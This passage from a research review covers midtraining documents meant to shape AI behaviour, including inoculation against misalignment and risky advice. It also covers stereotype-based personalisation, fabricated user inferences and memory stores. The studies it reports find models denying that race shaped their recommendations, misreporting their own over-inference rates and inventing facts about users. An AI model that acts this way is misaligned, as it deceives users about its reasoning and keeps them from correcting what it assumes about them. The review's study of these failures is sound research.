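| GLM-4.5-Air | 34 points | about 9 points | about 25 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11 points | about 7 points | about 4 points |

On either reading the gain shrinks, but the two readings disagree about which model depended more on the examples.

In a companion experiment that is easier to interpret, Baines and colleagues removed the worked examples for all the clauses and trained Gemma 3 12B on the demonstrations that fit both motives. With the full set of documents, the model followed the charter in 65% of conflicting cases, compared with 22% for the control. With descriptions alone, it did so in 37%, so the descriptions produced about a third of the gain without any worked examples.

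Results were worse in a second invented setting, a fictional version of the Python programming language, where models used the undemonstrated rules less often after supervised fine-tuning than before it. The models may have treated the omission as evidence. If hundreds of sample programs never use a feature, a model may reasonably infer that programmers avoid it, in which case the demonstrations have not left a true gap.

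### A general prior or hidden examples

These results leave open what the documents teach. They might change a model's general expectations, such as what sort of character an AI assistant is. They might also work as ordinary training examples in another format, in which case they would help only in situations like those they depict.

Several findings favour the second account. Tice and colleagues wrote their successful documents around the test scenarios, and acknowledge that this similarity may be the main reason the documents worked. Stories with a kindly AI companion, including a rewritten *Huckleberry Finn*, improved their test scores much less. OpenAI found that the effect faded as the tests became less like the documents. In the charter experiments, most of the gain in Gemma 3 12B depended on worked examples.

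But examples alone cannot explain all the results, since descriptions of the charter had some effect without them, and Anthropic's stories reduced blackmail without being about it. The *Huckleberry Finn* result may differ because of scale. Tice and colleagues suspect that models with 6.9 billion parameters cannot generalize from gentle fiction to a high-stakes dilemma.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) varied the content of the documents more systematically in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They extended inoculation prompting to midtraining by adding a new word to a 120-billion-parameter base model's vocabulary and training the model on documents that explained it. The word named a special mode in which AIs misbehave for research purposes. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, with prompts that placed it in this mode, and tested it outside the mode. It gave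 risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but not trained on the documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%, respectively.

Documents about AIs that deceive people or help malicious users also reduced risky advice, although they did not focus on it, which is evidence that the model learned something broader than the examples. But documents about a mode in which the AI relates everything to baking also helped somewhat, so part of the effect must come from something other than the documents' safety content. When the researchers used reinforcement learning instead, the baking documents failed to contain the misbehaviour, and a mixture of all the unsafe topics worked most consistently.

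The method did no better overall than ordinary inoculation prompting, and it was fragile. It did not work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model, and telling the 120-billion-parameter model that it was in "quarantine mode", without using the new word, raised its rate on the broader tests from 17% to 37%.

Documents probably do shift a prior, but mostly for situations close to the ones they describe. They have a broader effect when they cover varied cases and include worked examples. A developer who can write such examples for a gap could often put them in the fine-tuning data instead. Midtraining would be most valuable for the gaps that nobody has thought of, where the evidence for it is weakest.

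### What an experiment can show about causes

Even so, these studies can isolate the effect of the added documents, which comparisons between finished models cannot do. Reward models built on Llama favour "Freedom" and those built on Gemma favour "Love", but Llama and Gemma differ in their corpora, design, vocabulary and fine-tuning, any of which could be the reason. In the charter experiment, the models started from the same network and were fine-tuned on the same demonstrations, but were trained on different documents in between. Those documents caused one model to favour the charter and another to save money.

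The same reasoning applies to "Alignment Pretraining", with some reservations. Because pretraining is expensive, Tice and colleagues ran each condition only once, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the largest effect, because it appeared whether they added the aligned documents throughout pretraining or only near the end.

Synthetic documents show what text can do to a model, but the filtered model comes closest to measuring the effect of text already on the web. Removing most discussion of AI lowered the misalignment score on the article scenarios from 45% to 31% before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the difference was 4 points with no system prompt and 10 points with the prompt "You are an AI assistant." Ordinary web text therefore seems to influence how a model expects an AI to behave, and fine-tuning removes some but not all of that influence.

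None of these experiments varied what the corpus contained about freedom, family or religion. To trace the difference between Llama and Gemma to particular text, someone would have to pretrain matched models on different amounts of that text, train them into reward models on the same comparisons, and check whether their scores differed.

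## Guessing a user's preferences from group stereotypes

At the start of a conversation, a deployed assistant has only its prior over users and whatever the user has typed. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks, "What color is a football?" The spelling suggests an American, for whom a football is brown. If the user had written "colour", black and white would be the better answer. Jin and colleagues call it implicit personalisation when a model adapts its answer to a trait it has guessed.

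An assistant that uses a group stereotype first infers the user's group from cues, then infers the user's preferences from the group. Suppose a cue makes it 70% likely that a user belongs to a certain group, and 60% of that group like a certain kind of film, compared with 30% of everyone else. The chance that this user likes it is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 51%. An assistant that assumes the user belongs to the group would put the chance at 60%, and one that also assumes all members share the majority's taste would put it at 100%.

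An assistant could also infer preferences without guessing the user's group. If a user mentions miso soup and the assistant suggests Japanese food, the mention of soup alone may explain the suggestions. They would look the same either way, so some researchers try to measure a model's inferences about the user separately from its recommendations.

### Measuring a model's picture of the user

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, built 14,000 conversations from templates. In each, a simulated user greets the assistant and then asks for advice about a food, a drink, a hobby or a character trait in six further rounds. Some users state an identity in the greeting, such as being 16 years old. Users discuss either neutral items, such as bread, or items associated with a group, such as miso soup or beer. The conversations cover 13 groups, defined by age, gender,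 race or socio-economic status. The researchers tested instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

Most of the 404 group-related items came from social science articles, which recorded real preferences as well as stereotypes. Some of the cues are therefore evidence about a user's group, and the experiment cannot separate a prejudiced guess from a reasonable one.

To see what a model assumed about a user, the researchers added the unfinished sentence "I think the race of this user is" and recorded the model's internal state at that point. A linear probe, a simple classifier based on weighted sums of the numbers in that state, then labeled the state with a group or "no information". The researchers had trained the probes on greetings with and without a stated identity.

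They also used the unfinished sentence to measure surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives a word. If "Asian" has a probability of 0.2 and "white" has 0.1, their surprisals are 1.6 and 2.3, and "Asian" counts as the model's guess because its surprisal is lower. This method always produces a guess, even when the model has no real basis for one.

Finally, they asked the model direct questions, such as "What is my race?", and made indirect requests, such as for a story about the user at a festival from their own culture. A program searched the answers for words that name a group.

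When users stated an identity and kept to neutral topics, the probes could usually still recover it after six rounds. Depending on the attribute, their average accuracy was 91 to 99% for Llama and 87 to nearly 100% for Gemma. For OLMo, it was 92% for socio-economic status, 75% for race, 67% for age and 44% for gender.

### Stereotyped topics with no stated identity

The next table covers users who never stated an identity. Each cell shows how often the probe picked the group after six rounds on neutral topics, and then after six rounds on topics associated with that group.

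| Attribute | Group | Gemma | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Child | 100% → 100% | 90% → 95% | 1% → 36% |
| Age | Teenager | 0% → 42% | 0% → 20% | 0% → 1% |
| Age | Adult | 0% → 11% | 0% → 12% | 0% → 9% |
| Age | Older adult | 0% → 21% | 0% → 1% | 0% → 2% |
| Gender | Female | 36% → 93% | 0% → 20% | 0% → 0% |
| Gender | Male | 61% → 72% | 0% → 11% | 2% → 11% |
| Race | Asian | 7% → 99% | 0% → 25% | 0% → 0% |
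| Race | Black | 28% → 87% | 0% → 13% | 0% → 0% |
| Race | Hispanic | 0% → 89% | 0% → 54% | 0% → 5% |
| Race | White | 8% → 26% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Socio-economic status | High | 19% → 66% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Socio-economic status | Low | 77% → 86% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

How the guesses change between topics is more informative than how often each guess appears on one topic. On neutral topics, Gemma's probe picked "child" every time and picked a gender in 96% of cases, though no user had hinted at their age or gender. The probes were trained only on greetings, so they may be unreliable later in a conversation. The probe and surprisal results also differ for OLMo, whose probe never picked "female". By surprisal, OLMo guessed "female" in 74% of conversations on topics associated with women, up from 16% on neutral topics.

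When asked directly, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2.4% of answers. They named it more often when asked indirectly. Llama's answers named Hispanic identity 34% of the time after topics associated with Hispanic people and never after neutral ones. For Asian identity, the figure rose from 2% after neutral topics to 26% after associated ones, and one story about a festival featured Korean street food and K-pop. The share of Gemma's answers that mentioned women rose from 20% to 40%. Hardly any answers named a socio-economic group, but the keyword search would have missed hints such as "budget-friendly".

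### When the topics conflict with a stated identity

If a user says he is a man and then asks about clothing design, an assistant can treat the question as evidence of his hobby without revising its estimate of his gender. To test whether models do this, Neplenbroek and colleagues had users state one identity and then discuss topics associated with another.

Stereotypes overrode users' stated gender more often than other attributes. When men discussed topics associated with women, the probe picked "female" 41% of the time for Gemma and 29% for Llama. When women discussed topics associated with men, it picked "male" 29% of the time for Gemma and 39% for Llama. Results for non-binary users were worst with Gemma, whose probe picked the stereotyped gender 56 to 60% of the time and the stated one 27 to 37%.

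Gemma's probe classified 74% of Black users as Hispanic when they discussed topics associated with Hispanic people, but topics associated with White people rarely led it to classify other users as White. Llama's probe correctly identified users who said they were Black or Hispanic at least 96% of the time. Errors were less common for socio-economic status, which Gemma's probe misclassified in 10 to 17% of cases and Llama's in none. Results for age varied more. OLMo's probe classified 91% of teenagers as children when they discussed children's topics, but it also did so for 65% of teenagers who discussed neutral topics.

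These conflicts affected Gemma's answers as well as its internal state. In indirect answers, mentions of the stereotyped gender rose by 8 to 20 percentage points.

As a remedy, the researchers tried steering, which changes the model's internal state while it writes an answer:

new state = old state + N × (the probe's weights for the target group).

They applied this steering at ten layers and chose N separately for each model. Steering towards the stated identity worked, but its effect was arguably too strong. For men who discussed topics associated with women, it raised the share of Gemma's indirect answers that named only men from 46% to 81%, compared with 57% on neutral topics without steering. The method therefore made the model bring up the user's gender more than it would have without the stereotype's interference. With a larger N, the text broke down into repeated words such as "son".

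For users who had stated no identity, the researchers steered the models towards "no information", which worked much less well. Gemma's mentions of women fell slightly, from 40% to 35%, but Llama's mentions of Hispanic identity rose from 34% to 42%. The probe had learned "no information" from bare greetings, which may poorly represent a long conversation in which the user hasn't mentioned their race.

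### Recommendations for universities and neighbourhoods

In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent about 120,000 automatically generated requests to seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The requests were for recommendations of American universities, or of neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some stated the user's race, as in "keep in mind, I am Black". Others mentioned things associated with a racial group, used features of a dialect, or gave no hint of race.

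The researchers averaged the share of students or residents of the user's race across the recommended places. For a Black user, three neighbourhoods that are 10%, 20% and 60% Black average 30%. Stating a race raised this average a good deal for every group except White users. Mentioning things associated with a race raised it less, but consistently. Dialect had a minimal effect that was only sometimes statistically significant.

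Even when users stated their race, and so might have wanted it considered, the models could assume a narrow range of preferences for the group. The neighbourhoods Llama 3.1 70B suggested to Black users hold only 7.8% of the cities' Black residents, while those Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested hold over half. When explaining their university suggestions, the models tended to stress science and engineering for Asian users and agricultural programmes for Black users. No real users rated the lists, so the study doesn't show how many people would have welcomed them.

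The researchers then asked each model, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" When users had only implied their race, the answer was yes at most 7.7% of the time. The neighbourhoods Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended to Black users averaged 36.5% Black residents when the answer was yes and 17.1% when it was no. The average was 12.5% when the request contained no hint of identity. The average after a "no" was higher than the average with no hint in all 42 comparisons across the seven models, both tasks and the three non-White groups, though in one case by only 0.01 percentage points.

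A denial could be accurate in a narrow sense. If a student mentions volunteering for an organisation that serves Black communities, the model may respond to the organisation without guessing the student's race. The student would still not know that the remark had changed the list.

Answers aren't neutral even when users leave out every cue. The universities GPT-4o recommended averaged 79.0% White students for White users and 77.6% for users who gave no hint of their race. Users of other races therefore have to reveal more than White users do to get recommendations that reflect their race.

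### Names, dialects and real conversations

Real conversations contain weaker cues than these. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used thousands of conversations from PRISM and Community Alignment, whose participants had reported their own demographics. The researchers asked Kimi K2.6, a far larger model than those in the 2025 study, to guess seven traits of PRISM users. It did better than always guessing the largest group on only two traits, gender and English proficiency.

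They then added questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics to the conversations and tested three smaller models on them. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the two most distant groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. Recommendations for individual conversations differed by as much as $20,000. The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice better than the user's demographics did. The models tended to recommend higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about job hunting. Younger people discuss job hunting more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower figures. This could happen without the model guessing anyone's age.

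This is an important qualification to the 2025 results, but it concerns questions where the user's tastes should make no difference. Small gaps in salary advice do not rule out larger gaps in film or food suggestions.

The kind of cue matters too. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds across 14.8 million prompts. One kind was names, which appeared as saved memories such as "User name is Tyrone". The table shows how often each model classed the user as Black when the prompt contained a cue associated with Black Americans.

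| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% |
| First name (three lists) | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% | close to 0% |
| African American Vernacular English | 14.5% | 9.7% | 0% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% | under 2% |

OLMo never classed a user as Black on the basis of dialect, yet its advice differed more between the dialect and standard English than either other model's did. Wording can apparently change a model's answer without the model guessing the user's group. In eight of nine combinations of model and task, one cue favoured Black users and another favoured White users, so an audit that uses only names could reach the opposite conclusion from one that uses dialect.

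*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast across seven models. Answers differed significantly between groups in one of 24 combinations of task and trait when the system prompt gave the user's name, in nine when the model saw a real person's earlier conversation, and in 20 when the user stated the trait in the prompt. Models may treat a stated trait as a request to use it. That becomes a problem when an assistant saves the statement and later applies it to an unrelated question. *PersistBench* (2026) counts it as a failure when saved beliefs or identity cues influence an answer that should be neutral.

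Demographic cues can shift recommendations even when a conversation is full of them. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, compared models' film recommendations after matched conversations with and without demographic cues, all written by GPT-4o. Cues associated with Black people and with children shifted the recommendations in all five models tested, while cues associated with White people shifted them in none. The shift was often larger when the model's internal states differed more between the two conversations, with correlations of up to 0.87.

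Yan and colleagues then weakened that difference in three of the models. If h is the internal state and v is a direction of length one associated with a cue, the new state is

h − α × (v · h) × v.

Setting α to 1 removes the component along v exactly, and larger values subtract more than that. In Mistral 7B, removing the gender direction cut the share of films with gender associations by 17 percentage points and left the share of race-related films almost unchanged. In Qwen3 8B, the shares of race-related and age-related films fell together. Instructing the model to ignore demographics often had a smaller effect, and occasionally moved recommendations the wrong way. The researchers acknowledge that v might represent topics associated with a group rather than the group itself.

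None of these studies traces the stereotypes to pretraining, because they tested only models that had already been fine-tuned. Pretraining text is a likely source of the link between miso soup and Asian people, but fine-tuning could have strengthened or weakened it, or taught the model when to act on it. The reluctance to name a user's race probably comes from safety training. A first step towards separating the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning would be to run the same tests on base models, as Christian and colleagues did for words about agency and communion.

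### When a group-based guess is defensible

An assistant that ignores every cue falls back on a default that suits some users better than others, so the choice is often between guessing from that default and guessing from the user's group. Suppose the assistant knows for certain which group a user belongs to, and 60% of that group like a certain kind of film. If it knows nothing else about the user, suggesting such a film is more likely to be right than wrong, but it is wrong for 40% of the group.

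Whether those odds are good enough depends on how much harm a wrong guess does. If a welcome suggestion does 1 unit of good and an unwelcome one does c units of harm, the suggestion does more good than harm on average when 0.6 is greater than 0.4 × c, so c must be below 1.5. Skipping an unwanted film does almost no harm, but moving to the wrong neighbourhood does far more harm than being asked a question first. Knowing the user's group must also improve the estimate. If 58% of all users like such films, it changes the estimate by only two percentage points, which hardly justifies the risk of assigning someone to the wrong group.

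Suppose the user then says they dislike these films, and that someone who dislikes them is 50 times likelier to say this than someone who likes them. The odds that the user likes them were 60 to 40, or 1.5. Dividing by 50 gives odds of 0.03, a probability of about 3%. For a member of a group in which only 30% like the films, the same remark would lower the probability to just under 1%. After one clear statement, the group makes almost no practical difference. A model that keeps suggesting the films is not updating properly, even if its 60% was accurate. Real remarks are often vaguer, though, and evidence may build up over several rounds.

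Even an accurate guess is open to the moral objection that a person should not get a different answer because of what other people like. The 40% get a worse answer for that reason, and some of the 60% may resent the assumption even though it is right. Kantharuban and colleagues argue that using race in this way, when the user has not asked for it, is akin to discrimination. They point to redlining, which denied housing and services to members of minority groups outside certain areas of American cities. A model might correctly predict where Black residents live largely because redlining limited where they could live, and its recommendations would then help preserve the pattern.

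Adaptation can still help people whom the default serves badly. The person who wrote "colour" is better off hearing about a black and white ball. Yan and colleagues warn against removing every age-related adjustment, because a child benefits from suggestions suited to children. Kantharuban and colleagues also accept that ignoring identity can deny some users the quality of service that others get by default.

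Jin and colleagues propose judging each adaptation by whether it does more good than harm, whether it is legal, and whether people who know about it would accept it. They consider cultural adaptation good for users, but consider it harmful to give unequal answers to students from different socio-economic backgrounds. A film suggestion based on a guess with a 60% chance of being right might do slightly more good than harm and still be unacceptable to people who were never told about it.

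Telling users what a model has assumed about them would meet part of that objection and let them correct any mistakes. But the models in these experiments often gave misleading answers about their own assumptions, so the information would have to come from another source, such as a probe. Yida Chen and colleagues designed a dashboard like this in 2024. Such a dashboard might also expose traits that a model has made up without even a stereotype to base them on, which is the problem the title of *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) refers to.

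## Inventing preferences and storing them as facts about the user

An assistant that suggests Japanese food after a user mentions miso soup is at least relying on an association. Assistants also tell users things about themselves that nothing in the conversation suggests. *The Personalization Mirage* treats both as over-inference, meaning claims about a user that go beyond what the user's statements support, and measures how often models make them.

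### Three facts and a request

The researchers assembled 150 fictional users, each with a profile of 15 attributes, and showed the models only three things that each user had said. One had mentioned working as a software engineer at a Seattle start-up, going rock climbing, and owning a cat that knocked over a cup of coffee. Twelve models from seven families then did six tasks for every user, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's home. Their answers contained 143,616 claims about the users. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the claims into four classes:

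- **Grounded** claims restate what the user said. "The user enjoys rock climbing" is grounded if the user called last weekend's climbing amazing.
- **Reasonable** claims go one common-sense step further. A user who reports watching anime until 4am "might be a night owl".
- **Stereotype** claims rely on what people associate with a group. One model told a software engineer, who had not described their home, that it had "a modern and functional design".
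- **Fabricated** claims have no basis in the evidence. A model told a user who had mentioned only climbing and a cat that they were looking to meet someone who shared their "passion for adventure".

Over-inference includes both stereotyped and fabricated claims. Its rate ranged from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B and averaged 41.6%. Fabrications made up 31.1% of claims and stereotypes 10.5%, so a study that counted only stereotypes would miss about three quarters of the over-inference.

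The rate depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Grounded | Reasonable | Stereotype | Fabricated | Over-inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 15.0% | 27.2% | 19.8% | 38.0% | 57.8% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 12.0% | 39.8% | 7.8% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Say what stresses the user most | 22.0% | 38.2% | 9.1% | 30.7% | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend in a new city | 26.0% | 35.3% | 10.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
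| Write a dating profile | 34.0% | 37.5% | 4.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Choose a birthday gift | 40.0% | 32.9% | 8.8% | 18.3% | 27.0% |

A model can use the information it has to choose a gift, such as a chalk bag for a climber. But it has no information about the user's home, so almost any description of the home has to be a guess.

A third of the users fitted common stereotypes, a third defied them, and the rest did neither. All twelve models over-inferred less about users who defied stereotypes (37.0% on average) than about those who fitted them (44.8%). The models saw only three facts about each user, not the full profile, so those facts probably caused the difference. For example, a model has less reason to assume that a kindergarten teacher who knits and deadlifts 500 pounds has a typical kindergarten teacher's preferences.

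### What the 42% includes

Some of these tasks are almost impossible to do without inventing details. A user who asks what their home looks like is inviting a guess. Another prompt asked for a "convincing" letter of recommendation, which needs achievements that three remarks about work and hobbies can't supply. Every model also had instructions to be "specific and personalized".

The scoring rules push the rate up further, because the judge could not treat the request itself as evidence. If a user asks for a weekend itinerary, the claim that they are planning a weekend trip counts as fabricated, as does the claim that someone who asks for a dating profile hopes to meet someone. The researchers accept that this makes the rates for such tasks an upper bound. The rate for gift advice, still 27.0%, is a better guide to how often models fabricate claims when they could have kept to the evidence.

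Only one model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged the claims. A human annotator checked 400 of them without seeing the model's labels, and the two agreed 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference. The human labelled slightly more claims as over-inference than the model did, so the model does not seem to have overcounted. But both followed the same rules, so their agreement does not test whether the rules are right. Claude Opus 4.7 also judged Claude Opus 4.6, which came second best at 35.4%. Since some judges favour answers from models in their own family, the ranking of models is less certain than the finding that all of them over-infer.

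Even if the engineer's home is modern and functional, the sentence still counts as a stereotype because the model had no evidence for it. The rate therefore measures how often models make unsupported claims about people, not how often those claims are false.

### What models know when asked directly

In a separate test, the researchers gave each model the same three facts and asked it to list everything it could reasonably infer, explain its reasoning, and mark which claims the user had stated outright. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of these claims incorrect. Models can evidently work out what three facts support, but they make little use of that ability when they write a letter or a profile.

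The comparison somewhat favours the models, because a model that lists its own inferences can leave out the doubtful ones. Recognising a bad claim after making it is harder. The researchers tested this by asking each model to classify the claims in its own answers. Given one answer from the worse half of a model's output and one from the better half, the model's classifications ranked the two correctly between 58% and 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

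The absolute figures from these audits were much less useful. Qwen3-8B reported an over-inference rate of 13.0% for itself, against the judge's 48.7%, while Kimi K2.5 reported 58.2%, against 43.1%. Across the twelve models, those that reported less over-inference tended to over-infer more, with a correlation of −0.60. The confidence interval includes zero, so the pattern may not hold for other models. Still, a low self-reported rate is not a good reason for a developer to choose a model.

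*The Personalization Mirage* calls the gap between what models know and what they write a form of "behavioral dishonesty". The term seems too strong for a letter of recommendation, since a human writer who barely knew the candidate might also invent details without believing them.

### Two priors that could supply the details

The paper suggests three causes: long answers contain more claims, pretraining supplies typical details where evidence is missing, and some genres require specifics. It did not test the pretraining explanation and, like the studies of stereotypes, used only fine-tuned models. Results varied little across the seven model families, which is equally consistent with similar pretraining text, similar fine-tuning, or the shared prompt.

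Two fifths of the claims in the letters of recommendation were fabricated, and only 7.8% were stereotypes. A phrase such as "mentored junior colleagues" is typical of these letters, whoever the candidate is, so it may come from the model's prior over answers (its sense of what such letters contain) rather than from any prior over users. In that case, the model has not yet assumed anything about the person, but the phrase becomes an assumption about them if the assistant saves it and reads it back later.

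### How a guess turns into a stored fact

Many assistants now store notes about their users between conversations. In a pilot with two fictional users, the researchers had each model keep a structured profile of each user and update it over eight rounds, each with a new message from the user. GPT-5.5 averaged 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round and 125 after the eighth. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 15.5 to 104.5, while GPT-5.4 nano stayed at about 15.

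The five models whose profiles grew fastest removed only 0.4% to 5% of attributes from one round to the next. GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen3-8B removed 70% to 82%, so they largely replaced the profile each round. The researchers found no case where a model withdrew an inference because the user had contradicted it. GPT-5.5 recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" for one user in the second round and kept it after the seventh, when the user described their first visit to a big city for fun.

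The set-up encouraged this growth, because the profile had a field for predictions and the prompt told models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. Two users are also far too few for precise figures. The lack of withdrawals is more informative than the growth, since the prompt allowed models to withdraw contradicted entries. However, GPT-5.5 may not have seen a first pleasure trip to a city as a direct contradiction.

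A tentative guess about a user can become a stated fact when an assistant saves it. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested two products, mem0 and LangMem, that condense conversations into short stored statements. In a small set of constructed cases, both always rewrote a tentative remark as a flat assertion, while a store that kept the original wording never did. Models that later read the notes responded mainly to how confident the wording was, and much less to who had supposedly said it. An assistant that reads "User prefers quiet restaurants" cannot tell whether the user said so or an earlier conversation merely suggested it.

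Records from real users are more reassuring. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about people who donated their data. Of the 80 users in the sample, 65 had saved memories. ChatGPT had saved 96% of the memories without an explicit request. Nearly two in five memories recorded a preference, wish or goal.

GPT-4o compared each memory with the user's history and rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." That is probably true, but the user might have been choosing music for someone else.

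The 9% in the two lowest categories is far below the 42% in *The Personalization Mirage*, mostly because the studies measured different things. ChatGPT was saving notes from what people told it, whereas the twelve models were writing about users they had little information on. The 9% could also be too high or too low. GPT-4o did not see files that users had uploaded, so it marked some accurate memories as unsupported. But the history it used as evidence included earlier memories, so one unsupported memory could have made a later one look supported.

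ChatGPT's memory has also changed. Caswell explains in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* that users used to manage a list of saved items, while the newer version writes a profile partly from inference. Its summary may not show everything. The donated entries may therefore be a poor guide to how often today's profile goes beyond the evidence.

### Real preferences in the wrong place

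An assistant can also misuse a preference that the user really has. MediaPost, a trade publication, describes a fault that Google calls "tunnel vision", in which the model relies too heavily on something it knows about the user. For example, someone may love coffee shops but not want them to dominate a plan for a trip to Australia. This differs from over-inference. Google's launch announcement for a personalisation feature, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, warns that hundreds of photos taken at a golf course might lead the model to assume, wrongly, that the user loves golf. Checking whether the preference is true would catch over-inference but not tunnel vision.

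*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this second fault. In its simplest version, each item pairs a request with one stored preference, and the model must decide whether the preference should determine the answer, contribute to it, or play no part. For example, a user who likes strongly rhythmic music might ask for something to help them sleep. When the preference should have been ignored, people ignored it 86% of the time. Four models did so between 6% and 38% of the time, even though the prompt told them to consider whether the preference applied.

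Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. Their results only partly support this. GPT-5 scored 12% and GPT-4.1 scored 28%, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored lowest at 6%. GPT-4.1 also generated all the original items, and human annotators then checked the test set and settled disagreements about the labels.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared assistants with and without memory on 1,700 questions about 20 users, whose profiles came from an existing set of long conversations. The questions tested whether models brought up irrelevant details, agreed with users too readily, or gave much the same answer to different questions. Adding memory lowered the overall score by 26.2% to 61.1%, depending on the model and the memory system.

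Part of that drop is inevitable, because an assistant without memory has no personal details to bring up. When a keen cook asked how HTTP differs from HTTPS, for example, it could not mention cooking. This explains the results on agreement less easily. GPT-4o mini's score for resisting users' false factual statements fell from 81 out of 100 without memory to between 38 and 44 with it.

Hu and colleagues found that memory systems retrieved entries even when none were relevant, and that models gave those entries more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Asking the model to check for relevance, or condensing the memories first, helped only somewhat. The most effective methods reduced misuse by up to 20%, but they often made the assistant up to 8.5% worse at recalling what it should.

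Feng and colleagues propose treating the request as evidence about what the user wants now:

P(intent | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intent, memory) × P(intent | memory)

Suppose the notes make it 80% likely that a user asking for music wants something rhythmic. People who want rhythmic music would ask for help with sleeping 2% of the time, and people who want calm music would do so 50% of the time. If this user asks for music to help them sleep, the weights are 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 for rhythmic and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for calm, so the chance that they want rhythmic music falls to about 14%. The preference in the notes is still true, but the wording of the request is stronger evidence of what they want now.

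Their method approximates this by having a language model rank the possible intents on each of the two factors and then adding the ranks. It reduced the severity of errors on the benchmark by 26% and fixed about 80% of a set of failures from a commercial assistant. The second figure covers only cases where the assistant had already gone wrong, so it doesn't show how often the method would drop a preference the user wanted applied.

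### How people react to inferences about themselves

Users might mind such guesses less than these results suggest. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that drew inferences from 18 people's own ChatGPT histories and asked them to rate 215 of those inferences. On average, participants were comfortable with them (4.0 out of 5) and more curious than upset. They judged 77% of the inferences accurate, but 14 of the 18 people were uncomfortable with at least one.

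Some of that discomfort came from errors. One participant had pasted in a job description, and the tool treated its details as facts about that person. It also treated another participant's single request as a habit. But participants objected to some accurate inferences too, often because the tool took something they had mentioned for one purpose and used it in a different context. One participant who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no reason for it to remember anything about family. Participants rated 166 inferences as accurate but thought 23 of them were not useful for the system to have.

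Participants were least comfortable with inferences that felt both intrusive and surprising, with an average comfort rating of 1.74 out of 5. Intrusive inferences that they had expected averaged 3.17. Comfort also depended on who would use the information, averaging 3.75 for the AI platform, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on a user's behalf.

The participants were all in the United States and mostly young and familiar with AI. They rated inferences made by the researchers' tool, which may differ from those made by ChatGPT's own systems. Participants had picked half of the rated inferences because they stood out, and the other half were the most sensitive of the rest, so 77% is not an estimate of overall accuracy. The tool had months of conversation to work from, whereas the models in *The Personalization Mirage* had three sentences.

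Participants wanted to correct wrong inferences, restrict who could use accurate ones, and let inferences tied to a single task expire. To do this, users need to see what the assistant has inferred and why. OpenAI now lists sources, such as a past chat or a saved memory, below some ChatGPT answers and lets users correct or delete some of them. It warns that the list "may not show every factor" behind an answer.

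### Recording where each item came from

*The Personalization Mirage* recommends labelling every stored item as stated by the user, inferred from particular evidence, or generated without evidence. Several recent designs do something similar. *Eywa* (2026) keeps the original evidence unchanged and stores revisable beliefs separately, with links to their sources. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) separates facts tied to a source from inferences, and notes that mem0 loses the record of where an item came from when it updates the item.

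*Belief Memory* (2026) attaches a confidence score to each conclusion and raises it as supporting evidence arrives, using a rule known as noisy-OR. For two pieces of evidence with strengths p₁ and p₂, the combined score is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Under this rule, two independent hints of strength 0.5 give 0.75, and three give 0.875. The scores come from a language model and, according to the paper, are not calibrated probabilities. They would also be inflated if an assistant counted its own summaries as new evidence. If it guessed once that a user likes jazz and then read two later notes repeating the guess, the score could rise from 0.5 to 0.875 without the user saying anything more.

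*Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a design that guards against this by tracing every item back to its original sources. Two notes count as independent support only if they share no source. The system also gives each item a role, such as observed event, user report, interpretation, or model assumption. An assumption can become a hypothesis, but no later step can turn it into an observation or a user report. Before an answer reaches the user, a separate check blocks or rewords any claims about them that lack suitable support.

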